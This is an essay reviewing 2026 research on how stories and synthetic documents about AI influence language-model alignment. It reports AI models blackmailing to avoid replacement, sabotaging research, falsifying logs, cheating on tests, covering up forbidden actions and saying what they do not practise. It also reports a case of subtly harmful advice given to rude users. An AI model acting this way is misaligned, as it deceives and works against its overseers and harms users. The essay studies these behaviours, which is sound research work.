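- The good AI often wasn't the main character, and little was at stake in what it did.
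- A model this small may be unable to work out from a loyal companion on a raft how an AI should behave when it could deceive its developers.

When the researchers told the model trained with the second collection to act as the virtuous being, it did better than the unfiltered model. They take this as some evidence that a model can learn a good character other than "AI assistant". It is hard to know how much the stories helped, because filtering alone had already reduced the rate from 45% to 31%. A fairer test, which Tice and colleagues also suggest, would compare stories and reports based on the same situations.

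### OpenAI's larger test

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model the company had released the year before. The researchers made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of the Tice study's documents about good AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about bad AIs, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, mostly through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

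On the Tice study's questions, the three versions ranked as expected, with the one trained on good documents best and the one trained on bad documents worst. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions chose the aligned action far more often than the original models had.

OpenAI then ran seven tests in chat, including real ChatGPT conversations that tend to lead models into deception and a version of the scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The good and bad documents led to similar scores on five of the seven. The version with good documents did better on blackmail, while the one with bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult situations.

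Both versions of the model did at least as well as the one trained on neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may help by drawing the model's attention to the subject, whatever the AIs in the documents do. If so, a story about a treacherous machine could be as useful as one about a loyal machine. OpenAI also mentions the less comfortable possibility that the documents made the models better at noticing when they were being tested.

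In the last tests, the model had tasks to carry out. Some gave it chances to break rules secretly, and others were coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The version with good documents did best on two tests, about colluding with other AIs and falsifying logs, and worst on one about checking long documents. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly.

OpenAI's result limits what the fall from 45% to 9% can show about a commercial model. The documents changed answers to questions that closely resembled them, but reasoning training had more effect on almost everything else. This is only one experiment, though, and OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few or come too late. The Tice study used about sixteen times as many in its main models. If the effects of good documents fade, so do the effects of bad ones, including novels about murderous computers.

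### What happens when post-training is ambiguous

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) later tested almost exactly the disagreement between Hubinger and the other commenters, using an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly. Others read about dispatchers who hire the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show which principle to follow.

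In new cases where the two principles conflicted, the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, usually followed the principle described in the documents it had been trained on. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the profit documents. When post-training was equally consistent with both characters, the earlier text determined which one the model adopted, as Hubinger's critics would expect.

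But Baines and colleagues overturned this by replacing just 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having been trained on 190 million tokens about it. The profit model's rate fell from 92% to 46%. This supports Hubinger, since slight evidence in post-training outweighed a great deal of earlier training text.

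When the researchers asked the charter model about its principles, it endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a questionnaire would not have detected the change. The documents also had much less effect when the researchers replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning. In that part of the study, some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then hired the cheapest crew anyway.

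The task was simple and invented, and most conditions had only one training run. Commercial post-training is also far more varied. If it sometimes rewards cheating by accident, those few cases could outweigh many documents about honest AIs. They could also make a model cheat even if it had never read about a dishonest AI.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. In their review of related work, Baines and colleagues report that Anthropic's training on documents about Claude's principles had benefits that lasted through reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues found that similar documents helped in several settings, but less when a model had to resist pressure. These studies all added text, and none repeated the experiment of removing existing discussion of AI from pretraining, so the evidence that ordinary web text makes models behave worse still comes mainly from one pair of small models.

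### Why the effect of science fiction is still unknown

The filtering experiment removed far more than fiction, because the blocklist also matched technical papers, company news and essays on AI safety. The improvement could therefore have come from removing stories like *The Terminator*, arguments about why a future AI might deceive its developers, or text that had nothing to do with misbehaviour.

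The synthetic documents include science fiction passages and plot summaries, but also research papers, news articles and lectures, and Tice and colleagues didn't report results for each type. OpenAI used the same documents, so its experiment can't separate their effects either. OpenAI calls the situations in the documents "fictionalized", but only in the sense that they are made up. That would include a made-up news report about an AI that hides a security flaw, which isn't much like a novel.

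All the machines in the two collections of fictional stories were good. None of these studies compared a model trained on stories about murderous computers with one trained on equally long stories about something else.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could write the same events as a short story, a film review, a news report and a technical paper, train a separate model on an equal amount of each, and test the models on tasks as well as questions. To measure the effect of existing fiction, they could train one model on a corpus with only stories about machines and discussion of those stories removed, and another on the same corpus with an equal amount of unrelated fiction removed instead.

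Future experiments could also vary the goals of the AIs in their training documents. The documents in both studies divide AIs into those that behave well and those that behave badly, which puts Skynet in the same class as the humanoids of "With Folded Hands", who harm people by serving them too thoroughly. A model trained on stories about Skynet might resist being switched off, while one trained on stories about the humanoids might refuse to let its user take a risk. Few of the questions in these tests would detect that refusal.

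## Writing new stories for models, and choosing what to keep

Claude became less likely to blackmail people in tests after Anthropic trained it on stories about well-behaved AIs, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this training and other changes Anthropic made after its models blackmailed a fictional executive in 2025. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that their small models learned much less from stories than from documents that closely matched the test.

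### Why Claude might have been continuing a story

Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Another part of the training, such as practice at useful tasks, might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on behaving as its pretraining text suggested an AI would.

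They now think the gap between training and the test was largely responsible for the blackmail. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the test Claude worked through a company's email by itself. They think Claude treats a prompt like that as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues it the way it expects a story about an AI to go.

In a test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a random name than when it was named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character, and that the model relied on other ideas of an AI when playing another character. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, and an unfamiliar name may also have made the scenario look more like fiction.

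They also found that misbehaviour became rarer during further reinforcement learning, even in a model that had seen none of the new documents. If Anthropic's rewards had caused the blackmail, it would probably have become more common. But those runs used only exercises that teach harmlessness, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. Training on coding tasks, which a model can sometimes pass by cheating, could still have contributed to the blackmail.

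Nobody has shown that the expectations came from science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned them there. They didn't remove novels or film reviews from the pretraining text, or compare the influence of fiction with that of essays on AI risk. The effect of the new stories shows that text can change a model's expectations of AI, but the stories could have worked just as well if the old expectations had come from somewhere else.

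### Twelve thousand stories about calm machines

A model that had only been through pretraining wrote the first stories. The researchers gave it Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and act, and a note that introduced the next text as a story by Claude about a superintelligent AI. They trained another model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary conversations, so that it could chat, and compared it with a model trained only on the conversations. The model trained on the stories did significantly better in tests that offer a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

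A second set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) concentrated on good "mental health". The AI in these stories sets boundaries, keeps its self-criticism under control and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes what it thinks and feels. Many of the stories are simply about dealing with an awkward user. Adding them to a collection of documents about the constitution cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. For example, if the documents alone had left a rate of 30%, the stories would have reduced it to between 10% and 23%.

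Blackmail fell furthest, from 65% to 19%, after training on a large collection that combined many positive stories with constitution documents written as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts. This drop can't be attributed to the stories alone, and a model that blackmails someone in about one run out of five is far from safe. A similar collection of more than 300 million tokens lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate kept falling as the collection grew, up to at least 350 million tokens.

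Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters. They believe the emphasis on psychological health is important but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. They don't report comparing their stories with stories about kind people, or about anything other than AI.

The benefits of Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI found that the effects of alignment documents tended to disappear afterwards. The two results may be compatible, since OpenAI trained its model to solve reasoning problems and Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour.

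A model can also learn about a good character without fully adopting it. After training on the constitution documents, Anthropic's models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic's most efficient training material contained no fiction in the usual sense. The researchers had first tried about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a temptation like those in the tests and resists it, but these only reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%.

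A set of advice conversations did equally well with only 3 million tokens. In these, the person has the dilemma and Claude advises them. In one, a security engineer at a power company wants automated defences to act without waiting for human approval. Claude discusses ways to respond faster, but says the company's own staff should decide how much to automate. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

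The 22% is an average over three tests of a finished model, while the 65% is a blackmail rate for a model with much less post-training, so these percentages don't show that advice works better than stories. But the advice results do suggest what might make a story more useful. For example, a story about a robot that refuses a bribe might teach more if the robot also explains to someone who is tempted why the bribe is a bad idea.

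### Stories without any machines

Stories with no AI in them can change how an assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, the person asking for help turns rude, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned model sometimes did the same. When a user insulted it partway through a conversation, it gave harmful advice 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a model fine-tuned only on harmless stories. It never did this to users who stayed polite. It told one rude user to bypass a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping.

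The hundred stories together are about as long as one novel. They were very concentrated, because the researchers wrote every one to show the same trait and used them at the end of training.

Models even picked up preferences that no character stated. In another experiment, the stories showed helpers giving good advice about spreadsheets, and the narrator described their posture and hands in ways that hinted they liked or disliked the work. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets, 16% after stories about helpers who disliked them, and 43% after neutral stories.

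The model copied some characters much more than others. In one set of stories, helpful characters talked about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The model copied the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10% of the time. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, it talked about crows more than bees. It also copied advisers with Yale sweatshirts more than those with cups from less prestigious universities, though the stories didn't draw attention to the difference.

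In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about people. If that holds up, a filter that flags stories about robots will miss much of what could influence an assistant, such as a charming poisoner in a detective novel. *Story Imprinting* also cites earlier work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who looked for the pretraining documents that most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

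A villain's resemblance to the assistant could also matter more than how much damage it does. HAL is polite, knowledgeable and helpful until the astronauts discuss disconnecting him, which is close to the pattern in the sabotage stories. The Terminator kills more people but hardly speaks, so these experiments suggest that a developer removing villains would do better to start with HAL.

That is a guess, because the stories in the experiments were only 500 to 1,000 words long and had no real plot. Simple triggered habits survived when ordinary chats were mixed into the training data, but in a model that had only been pretrained, the differences between characters were much weaker when the added text resembled pretraining text. A novel about a murderous computer makes up far less than 1.7% of a real corpus.

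In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recommend putting good AI characters into training data, because they think post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a model learned in pretraining. *Story Imprinting* complicates that theory, since an assistant that suddenly mentions bees is unlikely to match any character the model had already learned, but it supports the same recommendation about what to write. If human characters also carry over to the assistant, a patient nurse or an honest accountant might be as good an example for it as a virtuous robot.

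### Five thousand novels and forty thousand angels

The Hyperstition project, named after the term for a fiction that helps to make itself true, started as a joke. The blogger Scott Alexander worked with the AI Futures Project on its sceptical essay about self-fulfilling misalignment, and ended it by saying that if the idea were true, someone could solve the problem by writing a few thousand books about AI behaving well. Aaron Silverbook offered to do it. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) reprints the announcement in which Alexander awarded him $5,000 for about five thousand novels.

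In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook explains that he borrowed plots because language models are bad at ending stories at the right point. For about 2,000 of the novels, models summarised popular out-of-copyright books. Most of the other plots came from a collection called WikiPlots. He then had models add an AI companion who "doesn't turn evil in the third act". The rewritten novels that Tice and colleagues tested, including the one with an AI on Huck Finn's raft, appear to come from Silverbook's collection.

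The next collection avoided AI altogether. Silverbook's team generated 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each about angelic beings who are always good to people, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The idea was to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings, which would give it a good character to adopt, with no association with evil robots. Silverbook's second report, *Special Persona Training*, calls the results mildly positive. Blunt, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories, which he suspects were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough for models. He writes that he has become more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a character, and he doubts that anyone should tell a working assistant it is an angel.

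Anthropic may have had better results with stories because its models were much larger, because its stories were about AIs and often about their conversations with users, or because it combined the stories with documents that explained the constitution.

In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, on the funding site Manifund, Silverbook calls the $5,000 a useful "drop in the bucket" towards the cost of about a billion tokens. Unlike Anthropic's stories, the collections are public, so other researchers can check what is in them.

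### Finn's bedtime stories

In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, the literary scholar Ed Finn (2026) makes a broader case for new fiction. He argues that imagination depends on what it takes in, which he calls the "imagination diet", and he thinks developers have fed models mostly frightening tales about AI. He compares this to parents telling toddlers about every bad decision in history and only occasionally about something going right.

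Finn wants developers to monitor a model's training data closely. He notes that they already remove hateful text and conspiracy theories, but he thinks models also need "stories about robots behaving well". The stories should show values in use, because a constitution can list principles without showing what they require in a particular case. He doesn't expect this to produce a conscience easily, since developing one in people isn't easy either.

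Finn's argument rests partly on the usual view of the genre, that most of our common myths about AI are bad news, but the largest count of films found that AI is the villain only about half the time. He also treats it as settled that Claude acts like the AIs it has read about, while Kutasov and colleagues offer this only as a likely explanation.

The comparison with children partly weakens his argument. Children's books are full of wolves, witches and stepmothers, and few parents think they should be removed. A child usually hears about the wolf from an adult who makes it clear that what the wolf does is wrong, but a model gets that guidance only if somebody writes it down.

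### Removing, adding and explaining

A developer who worries about stories of rebellion can remove them from the training data, add better ones, or keep them and explain them. The explanation could be a short commentary next to each story, covering what the machine wanted, what it could have done instead and who was responsible. Each choice affects the four motives differently.

| Motive | Remove | Add | Keep and explain |
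|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | Fewer examples of deceit and violence, but less knowledge of how they happen | Little reason to, outside experiments | Discuss the alternatives the machine had |
| Servility | Filters for hostile machines would miss much of it | Encourages obedience, perhaps to the wrong person | Point out who could no longer refuse the help |
| Tragedy | Loses stories about makers' mistakes | Could encourage either care or resentment | Separate the wrong done to the machine from what it did in return |
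| Cooperation | A crude filter could remove good examples too | Shows a way to disagree without revolt | Make clear whom the machine helps, and at whose expense |

Removing stories is the least precise option. The filter that Tice and colleagues used couldn't identify a machine's motive, so it would discard a story about a heroic robot if something dangerous happened in it. Filtering also helped much less than adding good examples. A commenter on a Transformer article thought that censoring discussion of misaligned AI would help but wouldn't be enough, because the idea that power is attractive appears throughout human culture. Without robot stories, for example, a model could still learn about ambition from *Macbeth*. The results of *Story Imprinting* support the commenter's view.

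Removing fiction in bulk would also deprive developers of text they value. Roland and So explain that many engineers believe fiction covers a wide enough range of social situations to teach a model expressive language. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes how far companies have gone to get modern novels, including taking legal risks over pirated copies. They are unlikely to discard much of that text just because some of it features evil computers.

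The evidence is strongest for adding text. The good examples in the study by Tice and colleagues worked even though the model had also read ordinary web text, so new stories can help even if the old ones stay in. Developers also control what they add, while nobody knows how many rebellions are already in a corpus. But thousands of stories written by one model can be alike in ways nobody intended. If all the virtuous robots share a habit, such as never asking for a second opinion, a model trained on the stories might learn that habit too.

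No published experiment has tested adding explanations to existing stories. The advice conversations offer some indirect support, since including reasons improved behaviour much more than good actions alone. But the commentary would have to be right. A language model working from memory got Skynet's motive wrong, and a confident note giving the wrong motive could do more harm than no note. Developers could start with the few dozen machines people mention most often, which critics have already analysed.

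The strongest case for removal is for the experiment transcripts from which Claude 4 apparently picked up a deceptive character. They aren't fiction in the ordinary sense, since they closely resemble an assistant at work and name the model. Readers of novels would lose nothing if the transcripts were left out, but a model that hasn't read AI safety researchers' experiments will be less useful to them in designing new ones.

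### Should the good robots be servants or partners?

New stories about an AI behaving well could show a servant or a partner, and the two would teach different things. A servile machine appeals to a company because it does as it's told, but it will obey anyone. The false Maria in *Metropolis* follows orders perfectly, and in *Companion*, a man uses his obedient robot girlfriend to commit a murder. The humanoids of "With Folded Hands" have the opposite problem, because they care so much about protecting people that they stop listening to them.

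Stories about cooperation are better, but many of the genre's best machine partners would make poor examples for a commercial assistant. In *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, Mike secretly plots against the authorities who own him. In *Moon*, GERTY helps a wronged man by disobeying the company that runs the base. Murderbot pretends for years that its controls still work. Audiences approve because the writers put the owners in the wrong. An assistant that concluded from a few emails that its owner was in the wrong could use GERTY's example to justify doing what Claude did to the fictional executive.

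Anthropic's choices fall between the two motives. The researchers tried several instructions for generating the examples of an AI resisting temptation. One simply told the model to defer to human judgement. The one that worked best told it to oppose deception and object loudly to rules it found unjust, but to leave the final decision to people. The calm AIs in the 12,000 stories also set boundaries, which a pure servant wouldn't do.

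A useful new story might have a machine that openly disagrees, loses the argument and doesn't sabotage anything afterwards. Data comes close in the Star Trek episode "The Measure of a Man". He refuses to let Starfleet dismantle him, lets Captain Picard argue his case at a hearing and later offers to help the man who wanted to dismantle him, but he wins the case. Few fictional machines lose an argument gracefully, probably because losing that way makes a weak ending.

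Defenders of this middle position should admit that a machine that objects and then gives way will let the people in charge win even when they are the villains, as they are in many of these stories. Developers can answer that today's models often can't tell whether an employer is a villain, and that a model that gives way is easier to correct than one that doesn't. That answer is good as long as the people in charge are under some control themselves, which writing stories for models can't ensure.

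### What would go missing

Tragedy is probably the most useful motive for a model to know about. HAL in Clarke's novel breaks down because his orders conflict, and a model that helps people write instructions for other machines ought to recognise that problem. In *R.U.R.*, the managers spend an act arguing about which of them caused the revolt. Removing these works because they show murderous machines would also remove two of the clearest accounts of how the makers went wrong.

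Stories about wronged machines raise questions that AI companies may find awkward. One question in *Blade Runner* is whether anyone may own a being that can suffer, and an AI company has a financial interest in the answer. If it filtered out every story in which a machine has a legitimate complaint, its model would be worse at discussing the subject, and users would have no way to notice.

Stories about rebellion are harder to defend as examples, but people need them as warnings. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says, "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine." She was talking about people, but a model that checks another model's work for sabotage also has to know what sabotage looks like.

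Even wholesome stories have to include some bad behaviour, because a character can't show that it resists temptation unless something tempts it. Silverbook's team wanted each angel story to illustrate principles from Anthropic's constitution, and had trouble with opposing racism and preventing human extinction, for which the obvious antagonists were "a very racist guy and Doctor Apocalypse".

Whether excluding fiction from training data amounts to censorship depends on who loses access. A company that leaves a novel out of its training data doesn't stop anyone from buying it. But people also ask chatbots what to read and what a book means, so a book missing from several major models would become somewhat harder to find. Companies therefore have a reason to publish what they exclude and the rule they used, so that novelists can check whether a filter misclassified a tragedy as instructions.

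New stories raise a different worry, that a company is writing flattering fiction about its own product. Anthropic's instructions to the model that wrote its documents asked for a variety of tones, including criticism of the constitution, but required any Claude in the documents to behave exactly as the constitution says. That requirement makes sense for training, though it would make the documents misleading as journalism. This could become a problem if a model later draws on them when a user asks how reliable it is.

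Nobody has a good reason to ask novelists to write more cheerfully. *Machining Friction* argues that everything people write about AI contributes to what models draw on, "however diffusely". If the contribution is that diffuse, one more gloomy novel makes almost no difference to a model, though it may matter a good deal to the people who read it. A developer who wants more stories about good robots can generate 12,000 of them.

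### "Often generalizes poorly"

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, one of the three researchers who had recommended good AI characters in February, described the results of such training less hopefully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, at the company that had reported the stories' success seven months earlier.

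Kutasov and colleagues had already found one case of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. They would reply that some training generalises better. Training on the advice conversations worked even though they looked nothing like the blackmail test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic has used these methods on every commercial model since Opus 4.5.

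Baines and colleagues measured how far such training carries over in their invented shipping world. The models read about all seven of the charter's rules, but the worked examples in fine-tuning covered only five. Reading about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53%, so it still broke them nearly half the time. A smaller model's compliance rose from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described dispatchers following those two rules only in general terms, instead of showing them doing it. This supports Finn's point about showing values in use, and it gives stories an advantage over a list of principles.

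Real incidents are another reason not to rely too heavily on stories. Lindsey mentions attacks by Claude and other systems on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Some observers explain such cases as the result of training that rewards cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues never claimed that their methods would stop a model from cheating under those conditions. A model trained on 12,000 stories about calm, honest machines can still learn to tamper with tests if a badly designed coding exercise rewards tampering.

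Since stories are easy to produce, even a small benefit would make them worth using, but only if they don't make a model look safer than it is. The dispatcher models of Baines and colleagues kept endorsing the charter after they had mostly stopped following it, and a model trained on stories about good robots might similarly describe its own honesty very well without behaving honestly. Lindsey adds that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write will reveal less.

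Lindsey's team now spends much of its time working out why a model misbehaved in a particular case. The same methods could test the link with science fiction, which so far has only been described as "most likely". Researchers could look inside a model as it writes a blackmail threat and check whether the active patterns are those it uses for HAL and Skynet, for human blackmailers, or for trying hard to finish a task.
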